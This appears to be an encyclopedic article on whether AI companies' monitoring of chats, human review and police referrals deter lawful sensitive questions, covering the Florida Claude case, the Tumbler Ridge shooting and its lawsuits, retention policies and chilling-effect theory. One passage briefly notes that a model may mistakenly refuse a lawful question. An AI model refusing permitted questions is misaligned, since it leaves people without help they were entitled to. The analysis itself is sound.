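# Chilling effects of conversation monitoring on legitimate use of AI assistants

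## What is monitored, and what counts as a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from something lawful because they fear the consequences of being observed, or fear punishment. The term comes from free-speech law, and surveillance researchers now also apply it to reading, searching and private conversation. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are a recent case. To keep people from using the assistants to hurt others, the companies that run them store conversations, scan them for signs of misuse, let some staff read those the software flags, close accounts and occasionally notify the police. The scanning also covers lawful sensitive queries, which are questions on subjects such as abortion, drugs, violent thoughts or pathogens that people ask for legal reasons but would not want a stranger to see or misread. Monitoring plausibly deters some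 of these queries, but how many is disputed. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what the companies do with conversations and which changes in behaviour count as chilling.

### From a conversation to a criminal charge

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a dangerous-looking conversation into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, review by staff, referral to law enforcement, and use by prosecutors and courts. The paper covers only what reaches the state, so it leaves out the company's action against the account, which comes between review and referral. The case behind a September 2026 arrest in Lee County, Florida, went through most of these stages.

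On 26 September, a woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had got a new gun, according to the arrest report summarised in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The county sheriff says she uses AI like a "diary". Cheon and colleagues note that this kind of chat is private in one sense, because the user addresses it to no particular person and posts it nowhere. Unlike a paper diary, though, it is stored on a company's servers, where software and reviewers can read it.

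A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores prompts or replies for signs of prohibited or dangerous use. A flag is the mark it leaves on a conversation, which can lead to a refusal, a human reading or action on the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI has also worked on getting ChatGPT itself to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation. The Florida investigators described Anthropic's system more simply, as one that monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, though this police description may be imprecise.

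Next, a person reads the text. Anthropic tells users that by default its employees cannot open their conversations, except for chats that a user agrees to share as feedback and chats that need review to enforce its Usage Policy. Only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may see the second kind, so a flag can lead to staff reading a chat without the user having shared it. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can then dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer study. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. In the Florida case, investigators wrote that the statements went to a human review team because of their severity.

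Most enforcement affects only the user's account. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when it finds what it considers a bannable offence, and it may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and OpenAI's system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification.

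Proactive referral, in which a company reports a conversation to the police or another authority without being asked, is what made the Florida case news. Investigators usually need grounds for suspicion before they can get a warrant to read private messages, but here the company reads first and decides for itself what is suspicious. Under the Stored Communications Act, the US federal statute on the privacy of stored messages, the police generally need a warrant to obtain content, but a provider may volunteer it in certain cases, including an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Cheon and colleagues use the act as a benchmark but leave open whether it applies directly to chatbot companies.

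The companies' own thresholds are less clear. Anthropic's privacy policy, which took effect on 10 September 2026, sixteen days before the first of the Florida messages, allows it to share personal data with law enforcement where it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its policy on government requests, however, describes the emergency exception in terms of imminent physical harm or death. A threat to burn down an empty building might meet the first test but not the second. Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six American companies and found that none of the companies made clear whether its broad sharing provisions or its narrower safety notices took precedence, or disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. Referral is not automatic. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations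 about gun violence without telling the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

### How much of the Florida account is confirmed

Very little of this account comes from Anthropic, which had made no public comment on the case by early October. The sheriff's investigators supplied the wording and dates of the messages, as well as the account of the flag, the human review and the report to police. Their arrest report was not yet in the court file when the technology site Tom's Hardware checked, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). The "diary" remark became public second-hand, when Sheriff Carmine Marceno repeated it to the local outlet WINK News. Court records confirm the felony charge, dated 30 September. The court appointed a public defender and set the arraignment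 for 2 November. The police account is believable because the sequence of detection, review and referral fits what Anthropic tells its users in general terms. It is for the court to decide whether the woman meant what she allegedly wrote.

The charge falls under Florida Statute 836.10, which makes it a second-degree felony to send or post a written threat of killing, injury, a mass shooting or terrorism. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the threat must also be sent or posted in a way that allows another person to view it. A private notebook entry would presumably not meet that requirement, but a message to a chatbot may, because company staff can read flagged chats. If a court accepts that argument, the possibility of human review will be part of what makes the message a crime, which matters for anyone who uses an assistant to think aloud, not only this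 defendant.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. There is no official tally to compare with that count. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement, but it excludes referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative, according to Slashdot's extract.

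### Chats in court without a flag

A stored conversation can also become evidence even if no classifier ever flagged it. In civil litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including stored chats, through a process called discovery. A party may also come under a litigation hold, a duty to keep material that could matter to the case. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, treats discovery and litigation holds as one of the outside routes by which a chat can lose its confidentiality even when the company intends to keep it confidential. Government demands are another route. Anthropic explains in its report on such demands that American authorities may use a search warrant to request a user's prompts and the replies, while they can use subpoenas to obtain details such as a name or an email address. The company requires valid legal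 process except in emergencies and undertakes to notify the user, unless it believes the law forbids this or a rare exception applies.

All of these routes work only while the text still exists, so they depend on retention, the period for which a company keeps conversations, flags and classifier scores.

### What the companies keep

The periods for consumer accounts on Claude appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

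| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat that the user deletes | Leaves the visible history at once and the back-end systems within 30 days |
| Chats and coding sessions of a user who allows training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Data that a user submits with feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |
| Prompts and replies in a chat flagged as violating the Usage Policy | Up to 2 years |
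| Classifier scores for such a chat | Up to 7 years |

The last two rows matter most to someone with a sensitive question. A user who deletes a chat can ordinarily expect it to be gone within a month, but a flagged chat can be kept much longer, and Anthropic's retention rules give the user no way to shorten that period. The company may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the score marking it as a likely violation for up to seven. If the flag was a false positive, meaning that the system treated a lawful conversation as misuse, the company may hold the score for as long as five years after discarding the text that would show the mistake.

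The privacy controls that users can see do not turn off this monitoring. Anthropic keeps "incognito" chats out of ordinary model training, but it may still use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, enforce its policies and advance its safety research, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Christakis found that the temporary chat modes on the market generally still allow some short-term storage and access for security and abuse prevention.

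Christakis compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as their makers documented them in February 2026. All five providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but only Google warns users of this in the interface, telling them not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Among the five, a chat that a human has reviewed can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes it. Christakis also reports that all five train on consumer chats by default, though Anthropic describes training as something a user chooses to allow. Both descriptions can be accurate if the setting is already on when the user is asked to choose, but someone who has read only Anthropic's wording could easily think it is off by default. OpenAI's public statements on safety describe in some detail who reads a flagged chat but give no retention period.

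People review conversations for different reasons, which adds to the confusion. TechSpot mentions contractors who review the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot and can see users' prompts, uploaded photos and the edited results. Their job is to judge whether the output is accurate, not to flag content. That distinction may be little comfort to a user who uploaded an intimate photo, but users who fear the police are worried about different reviewers than users who fear embarrassment.

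### When users learned of it

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) was the plainest early announcement of police referral. The blog post, published on 26 August, dealt mainly with ChatGPT users in mental distress. In it, OpenAI also explained that it routed the conversations of users it detected planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might refer the case to law enforcement. It was not referring self-harm cases, to respect people's privacy. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described the passage as "buried" in a lengthy post and reported an angry reaction.

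On 28 April 2026, OpenAI stated that it tells the police when a user's chats point to a credible and imminent danger to other people. It had earlier written that it "may" refer a case. It also called its criteria flexible, explaining that a dangerous user may never spell out a target, a means and a time. That flexibility is sensible for catching real attackers, but it also means that a person cannot be sure of avoiding a referral simply by having no plan to describe.

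Anthropic gave its users more formal notice, but mostly about matters other than referral to the police. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* contains a dated summary of each revision, including the one that introduced training on consumer chats and five-year retention, which took effect on 8 October 2025 after a short postponement. None of the summaries from December 2024 to July 2026 mentions the police. The closest is a line in the July 2026 summary about clarifying when the company may share data with third parties. A clause that had always been in the policy would not appear in a list of changes, so this does not prove that Anthropic concealed anything. It does suggest that many people first heard of referral from the news, which in the Florida case included the sheriff's warning to users that they are "never truly anonymous".

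How people are told about monitoring matters because they respond to the monitoring they believe is happening. A rule has no deterrent effect if nobody has read it, while a single widely reported arrest may deter people whom no reviewer would ever have reported. Researchers use the term "salience" for how present monitoring is in a person's mind when they act, and it can rise sharply even if a company's practice doesn't change.

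### Four things that are not a chilling effect

The definition at the start has three conditions: the act must be lawful, the person must hold back from it, and the reason must be fear of the consequences of observation or punishment. Several related phenomena fail one of these conditions, so they are not chilling effects.

A model's refusal to answer may be mistaken and may leave the person worse off, but it is a failure of service rather than a chilling effect, because the person did ask. It can lead to a chilling effect later if the person concludes that the question was recorded against their account and avoids the subject from then on.

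Deterring real misuse is not a chilling effect, because the deterred use is not lawful. If someone who intends to attack a building decides against asking an assistant for help, the monitoring has worked as intended. If the allegation in the Florida case is true, deterring the woman from sending her messages would not have been a chilling effect either. A chilling effect could arise among people who read about her arrest. OpenAI acknowledges that users express fear and anger and talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. Someone who lawfully writes out violent thoughts to get rid of them may stop doing so.

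People who worry about privacy do not necessarily change their behaviour. Christakis cites research in which users who express concern still do not consistently protect themselves when they chat. A survey that finds widespread unease therefore shows a possible cause of chilling, but does not show that people have changed what they do.

The last source of confusion is substitution, where a person takes the question to a search engine, a model on their own computer or a professional instead. The company cannot distinguish this from the person not asking anyone. The person may lose almost nothing, or even get a better answer, as when someone asks a doctor. They may also lose a good deal if the other source is worse or they never get round to consulting it.

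A little arithmetic shows why the distinctions matter. Suppose that after a widely reported arrest the number of sensitive queries to an assistant falls by D. Then

D = C + S + M,

where C is the number of lawful questions that people drop altogether, S the number of lawful questions that they take elsewhere, and M the number of harmful requests that would-be misusers think better of. With invented figures, a fall of 100 might consist of 25 dropped questions, 65 moved ones and 10 deterred misuses, or of 80, 10 and 10. The company's logs would show the same 100 either way, and the harm to lawful users would be very different. D can also miss some of the chilling. A user who still asks about a medication but leaves out the drinking problem has held something back, probably at the expense of the answer, and the number of queries has not moved.

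### Afraid of what?

Even when fear clearly led someone to drop a lawful question, they may have feared something other than safety monitoring. Some people will worry that their chats will be used for training and that a model might one day repeat a private detail to a stranger. Others will be thinking of a lawsuit, a subpoena or their employer. Anthropic generally directs anyone who seeks data on a business customer to that customer first, so a worker on a company account has to consider the employer as well as the AI company. A data breach would expose chats to people who aren't bound by any of the rules. Christakis adds advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026, with personalisation that can draw on past chats. He also observes that even users who say they don't care about privacy care about their reputation and their job.

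These fears call for different remedies. Turning off training on Claude keeps a user's new chats out of the five-year training store, but those chats can still be flagged. Ending proactive referral would not weaken subpoenas. Shorter retention helps against both breaches and lawsuits, because deleted chats cannot be stolen or demanded, but it offers little to a person who fears that a reviewer will read a chat the same day. A survey question about only the "privacy" of chats combines all of these fears, and careless readers may wrongly attribute the total to safety classifiers.

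## The view that monitoring deters lawful use

Those who believe that monitoring suppresses lawful questions need only assume that it sometimes goes wrong, that users cannot predict which conversations it will misjudge, and that a mistake does the user serious harm. They do not have to assume that AI companies are malicious or even careless. The argument is much older than AI assistants. American judges and legal scholars developed it with newspapers and political dissidents in mind, and much of the worry about chatbots is based on it.

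### Legal error and the cautious speaker

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel rule that required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that even critics who had the facts right might keep quiet because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of doing so. He wrote that such critics "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

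The legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1978) built a general theory on this reasoning in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. Because courts make mistakes, a rational person who knows that an act is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will find otherwise. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2022) writes in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that Schauer regarded the subject as a "branch of decision theory". The speaker weighs the possible gain from speaking against the risk of punishment, which remains even when the speech is legal.

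An example with invented figures shows how small the risk can be. A woman looks after her father, who muddles his tablets, and she wants to ask an assistant how many of them would kill him. Say the answer is worth $20 to her. If the company takes her for a poisoner, she may lose an account that holds years of work and have to explain herself to the police, which she would pay $10,000 to avoid. Let b be the benefit of asking, p the chance of being misread and c the cost if that happens. She gains by asking only if

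b > p × c.

If the chance that the company misreads her is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 and she asks. She breaks even at 1 in 500, so she will drop the question even if she is 99.7% sure that the company would read her correctly.

Not knowing the odds makes matters worse. Suppose the company publishes no error rate, and she thinks 1 in 100 is as likely as 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, which raises the expected cost to about $50, so she stays silent even if she isn't unusually timid. A more cautious person who counts a rare disaster at three times its dollar value would stay silent even at 1 in 1,000. If a search engine offers an answer worth $15 at no risk, the assistant is worth only $5 more to her, so she will use the search engine even if the error rate is 1 in 1,000. All of this assumes that she thinks about being misread, and many users may not.

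Schauer also thought that protecting too much speech generally does less harm than protecting too little, a premise for which *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action* (Youn, 2013) cites him. The relative harm of the two mistakes determines how sure a reviewer should be before intervening. Let W be the harm of wrongly stopping a lawful conversation and H the harm of wrongly letting a dangerous one through. Intervention is worthwhile only if the probability that the conversation is dangerous exceeds W / (W + H). If the harms are equal, the threshold is one half, and if wrongful suppression is twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds. The premise is easier to accept for libel than for help with a pathogen. If H is 99 times W, the threshold falls to 1%, and a reviewer should act even on a suspicion that is almost certainly mistaken. Anyone who applies Schauer's premise to AI assistants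 therefore has to defend it separately for each subject.

There is also a legal gap, because Schauer wrote about government regulation and AI companies are private. Youn distinguishes cases where the state has broken a constitutional rule from cases where a valid law only enables private people to retaliate. In the private cases, she doubts that courts should presume in the deterred speaker's favour, since other people's speech is also at stake. A company that scans chats on its own initiative is even further from the constitutional doctrine. Its users could not ordinarily rely on the First Amendment against it, but Schauer's account of how a frightened person reasons still applies to them.

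Fear of monitoring can deter people from lawful conversations even if no one is monitoring them. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, makes this point in criticizing the Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers in that case complained that possible government interception had inhibited their confidential calls with clients, and the Court dismissed the case because they could not show that anyone was likely to have intercepted the calls. *Chill* argues that the lawyers were injured by giving up those conversations, whether or not anyone was listening.

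### Reading and thinking before speaking

Schauer considers a speaker who already has something to say, but Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, is concerned with the earlier stage when people are still forming their ideas. *Intellectual Privacy* (Richards, 2008) starts with freedom of thought and extends outwards to private spaces, the right to read and the confidentiality of communications. A summary of his 2015 book by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, defines intellectual privacy as protection from surveillance or interference while people think, read and talk with confidants, before their ideas are ready for the public.

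Richards argues that free speech depends on intellectual privacy, because people need somewhere to develop ideas before they defend them. In a *Christian Science Monitor* interview, "What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated", he warned that people without it become less willing to test new ideas, challenge common assumptions and debate rigorously.

Someone using an AI assistant may read its explanation of an extremist doctrine, type out a half-formed reaction and confess to finding part of the doctrine attractive, all in the same chat. A library's lending record would show only that the person had borrowed a book on the subject, but the chat log also contains the reaction and the confession, probably in words the person would disown a week later.

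Richards could object to monitoring even if a company's classifiers and reviewers never misjudged anyone, because a stranger would still have watched someone make up their mind, whereas Schauer's cautious speaker would have nothing left to fear from them. Much of Richards's case concerns what deserves protection, and no experiment could refute that part. But the claim that people explore less when watched is factual and needs evidence about behaviour.

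### Conformity instead of calculation

Penney shares the concern but thinks Schauer misdescribes the people involved. Deterrence works only on people who know the rule, estimate the risk and weigh it against the benefit. Penney cites many experiments suggesting that people often do none of these things. They rarely know the law, and one review of many studies rated the deterrent effects of criminal punishment "modest to negligible".

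Penney argues that people who are unsure how to act look for the norm that applies and follow it. They sometimes stay silent, but more often they say or do something safer and more conventional than they otherwise would have. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025) develops the theory at book length, and *Book review* (Chen, 2026) illustrates it with a crowded bus stop, where passengers form a queue although no law requires one, and anyone who stays out of it expects to board last. In an interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney added that the response is often unconscious and suggested that it evolved because ancestors who defied their group under threat were less likely to survive. The theory does not depend on this evolutionary explanation, which is hard to test.

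The evidence on crime is a weaker objection to Schauer than it looks. A burglar undeterred by the threat of prison usually wants something badly. The woman who mixed up her tablets gives up only an answer worth $20 by not asking, so even a vague and badly calculated fear may stop her. The studies that Penney cites give good reason to doubt that people calculate their risks, but they do not show that lawful users ignore risk.

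Penney names four elements that strengthen a chilling effect. The first is observation, since people who know that someone is watching drift towards the norms of the group they identify with. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), Koustuv Saha reports such a drift in his own research, where some participants posted less, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language after becoming aware that researchers were monitoring their social media. Saha expects the same of chatbot users who come to believe that someone is recording or studying their chats. A user might still ask for advice about a divorce, but without expressing their rage. The finding may not fully apply to chats that feel private, however, because social media posts already have an audience.

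Uncertainty, in Penney's sense, covers unclear laws, data collection and corporate practices. Users of AI assistants face a lot of this uncertainty. OpenAI calls its referral criteria flexible, and users who are not told when a human reviews their conversations cannot learn from experience how often reviews happen.

Penney uses "personalisation" to mean how closely a threat is aimed at a particular person or group. He told Hendrix that awareness of mass surveillance has some effect on behaviour, but the effect grows when people have good reason to think the watcher is interested in them. Chen reports that Penney finds the greatest chill where threats are personal. A privacy policy addressed to everyone should therefore deter people less than an email warning one user about one conversation. News of an arrest probably has an effect somewhere between the two, and should most deter readers who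 recognise their own habits in the story.

Power or authority concerns what the watcher can do to the person. An AI company can close an account that someone needs for work, and if it also refers cases to the police, the person faces the state's power too. Penney gives an example that combines several elements, in which American immigration agents tell protesters that they are in a government database. The remark makes people feel watched, leaves them guessing about the consequences and comes from someone with authority over them. It can have a chilling effect even if the database does not exist.

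Nearly every large AI service has each element to some degree, so no one can tell from the list alone whether a service's users are holding back. The list is more useful for comparisons, such as whether users hold back more after a company starts sending individual warnings.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Deterrence and conformity can produce the same silence, which makes them hard to tell apart from the outside. They lead to different expectations when a company changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

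| Situation | If users weigh risks | If users follow norms |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn that false positives are almost unknown | Lawful questions return | Some restraint remains while users feel watched |
| The company replaces bans with mild warnings | Users hold back less | Little changes, and a personal warning may increase restraint |
| Users know that someone is watching who cannot punish them | Users ask freely | Users ask in tamer language and confess less |
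| Restraint shows up in the logs | Mainly as missing questions | Often as blander questions |

Counts of sensitive queries would therefore miss much of what Penney describes. So would a remedy aimed only at accuracy.

His prediction about personal threats, however, does not help decide between the accounts. A warning addressed to one user also raises that user's estimate of p, so Schauer would expect it to deter more as well. Penney argues that the conventional theory cannot explain findings such as the fall in visits to Wikipedia articles that he measured after the 2013 surveillance disclosures. Yet he also told Hendrix that people may avoid sensitive reading because it could put them on a list, and avoiding a list is ordinary deterrence. Both processes may well occur, even in the same person.

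Penney stresses that how people conform under observation depends on the group they identify with. Members of an abusive online community, for example, may become more abusive when watched, because abuse is the norm there. In a private chat with an assistant, no group is present, so users have to guess at a norm, perhaps from the assistant's measured tone or from what a respectable stranger would think. If they do, monitoring is more likely to make their questions blander, but this extends Penney's theory beyond the settings he mainly studied.

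### The worry applied to chatbots

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, made his case in response to the Tumbler Ridge killings. OpenAI had judged that the killer's account did not meet its standard for telling the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. The justice minister threatened regulation, and British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

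Geist concedes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that, in hindsight, reporting the account would have been better than only banning it. He still opposes lower thresholds for reporting. He considers rules about what a chatbot may tell people far different from a rule that makes companies monitor what people tell the chatbot. If the threshold is too low, users could face police investigations or worse. The same reasoning would presumably extend the duty to text messages, emails and documents in cloud storage, and so to almost everything people write.

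He would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case beyond a flag or a ban, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. In a follow-up podcast, *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police*, Geist (2026) argues that neither Canada's Online Harms Act nor current models of AI legislation suit the problem, and calls for an AI Transparency Act.

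Geist argues from privacy and the growth of corporate surveillance but does not estimate how many people would stop asking questions. Schauer's reasoning explains how a lower threshold could deter them. It raises p, because a lawful user is more likely to be reported, and c, because a visit from the police is far worse than losing an account. A statutory duty would also make the government a cause of the deterrence, which would bring the case closer to constitutional doctrine that mostly does not apply to a company's voluntary monitoring. Publishing the standards and totals would reduce deterrence by making users less uncertain about p, though high totals would give some people better reason to keep quiet.

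Christakis is concerned that users hesitate before typing because they wonder whether the conversation is safe to have, however good the answer might be. He argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some to censor themselves or avoid a chatbot's most valuable uses, while others disclose too much because they wrongly assume that it is private. Clearer information might make the second group more guarded, which would be an informed choice even if it looked like a chilling effect in the company's figures. His study does not measure users' behaviour, so the claim about self-censorship is a reasonable expectation that still needs testing.

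### Who has most to lose

Christakis counts conversations that people would otherwise have within a protected relationship among the most valuable uses. Millions already discuss symptoms, medication and grief with chatbots, which have no equivalent of a doctor's professional secrecy. People who can afford a doctor or therapist lose little by avoiding the chatbot, but those with no such alternative may lose the only place where they would have asked. Saha also raises a health concern, because psychologists have long linked disclosing private thoughts and feelings to better mental health.

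Other people would face worse consequences. A ban or a police inquiry could lead a foreign student to lose a visa or a parent to lose a custody case. Penney expects a stronger chilling effect on people who have reason to believe that the authorities are targeting their group, and cites a 2007 study that found such an effect on Muslim Americans' internet use after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chen draws similar examples from his book, including women affected by Texas's 2021 abortion law and ethnic minorities in China.

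Past contact with the authorities may also matter. Penney points to Sarah Brayne's research on people who have gone through the criminal justice system, some of whom avoid social services and counsellors for fear that their records will follow them there. They could welcome an assistant as a substitute for a counsellor, unless they come to believe that it also keeps a file on them.

### The reader that cannot be embarrassed on anyone's behalf

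A sceptic may object that this argument treats a classifier like a human observer, when software does not gossip or think less of anyone. Saha observes that chatbots appeal to people partly because they can ask them things without feeling judged. If the chatbot does not inhibit them, it seems odd that a second program should.

This may be right for most chats, but a flag can bring in a human reviewer. A user who fears being read by a person can reasonably treat automated scanning as a small chance of that happening. The prospect can deter users even if the reviewer keeps the chat confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, although the state kept the names confidential. The majority held that disclosure to officials can deter people even without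 publicity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had not required proof that the rule actually burdened anyone. It is fair to ask for the same kind of proof that monitoring burdens chatbot users.

People also fear consequences other than embarrassment. They have reason to avoid a program that can suspend their account or start an inquiry, even if it can't form an opinion of them. Penney cites research on chilling effects from automated enforcement, including software-driven notices that demand the removal of copyrighted material online. In that case, users worry about the notice and what may follow from it.

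The objection is strongest for a system in which software checks a message, no person can read it and nothing is kept afterwards. Schauer's speaker would then have little to fear, and Richards's stranger would no longer be there. Penney's theory might still apply, because people who felt watched might make their questions sound more acceptable, but much of the research behind it concerns people who believed that other people were watching. Only experiments can settle whether monitoring by a machine alone has the same effect.

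## The view that monitoring and police referral are worth their cost

People who defend monitoring can accept that it stops some users from asking lawful questions, but they worry more about a company reading what looks like a plan to kill and telling nobody. Someone who drops a question can often ask a search engine or a doctor instead, and someone who loses an account can appeal, but the victims of an attack have no such remedy. Since February 2026, defenders have also had a case to cite.

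### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had used it to describe scenarios of gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to them. Its vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026). British Columbia alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

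On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two members of her family at home and then an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT, and it could not stop whatever she was planning offline.

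BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public* reports that four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and came away disappointed. In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated system. O'Leary also wrote that under its newer, more flexible criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today.

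O'Leary said the work on those criteria was done "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a rule that would have covered Van Rootselaar but had not applied it to accounts it had already banned. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, got Altman's assurance that the company would re-examine past cases.

The case is a problem for any rule that depends on imminence. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the reviewers who saw no imminent attack in June may well have been right. OpenAI still uses the word "imminent" in its policy, yet it would now report the same messages, so it must be reading the word more loosely than most users would.

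### The lawsuits

Victims' families brought the first seven suits in a federal court in California. In September a law firm announced 30 more on behalf of school staff and students (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

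*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. OpenAI has since also denied that the law required it to alert the police, in a motion filed some weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). This denial is consistent with OpenAI's voluntary referrals of users to the police, but it leaves those referrals dependent on company policy.

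In the same motion, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After several cautious answers in the autumn of 2025, she complained about the newer version and wrote that she would use another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but dangerous users can switch to another service just as lawful ones can. Stricter answers may have denied her some help while also moving her conversations where OpenAI could not see them.

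A ruling of 3 December in the same litigation bears on every user's privacy. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all of the shooter's chats and allowed only narrow redactions. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If courts eventually hold that the act does not apply, its limits on what a provider may voluntarily disclose to the police will not bind chatbot companies.

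### More than 200 referrals

Under the policy OpenAI published on 28 April, reviewers escalate a limited subset of flagged cases for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

On 30 October the company first indicated how often such cases end in a report to the police, saying it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the company referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer, during the quarter. This is probably the best single fact for the defenders. OpenAI appears very unlikely to report someone to the police for asking about poisons for a novel, so a fear of referral that stopped them from asking would be out of proportion to the risk.

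However, the figure does not show how many conversations staff read to find those 200. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also did not name the countries or agencies involved, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, say how many arrests or charges followed, or give a total for any earlier quarter. Nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals are rising or how many involved people who posed no danger.

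OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. The company approached the authorities more often in three months than governments asked it for content in the preceding six. OpenAI now appears to disclose content more often on its own initiative than in response to government requests, although most discussion of state access to chats concerns warrants and subpoenas.

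OpenAI also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when other websites carry that detail, and it will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained weapons. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. A historian loses some useful answers, but the company can apply the limits without suspecting the historian of anything.

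Other measures do depend on a judgement about the person. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. If recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will also become more cautious with information someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A crime writer or a person working through a violent memory could trigger these responses. Defenders can reply that ending a chat is much milder than a police visit and may happen early enough to make the visit unnecessary.

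OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

### The farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its statement that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo summarises the Brazilian story from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC.

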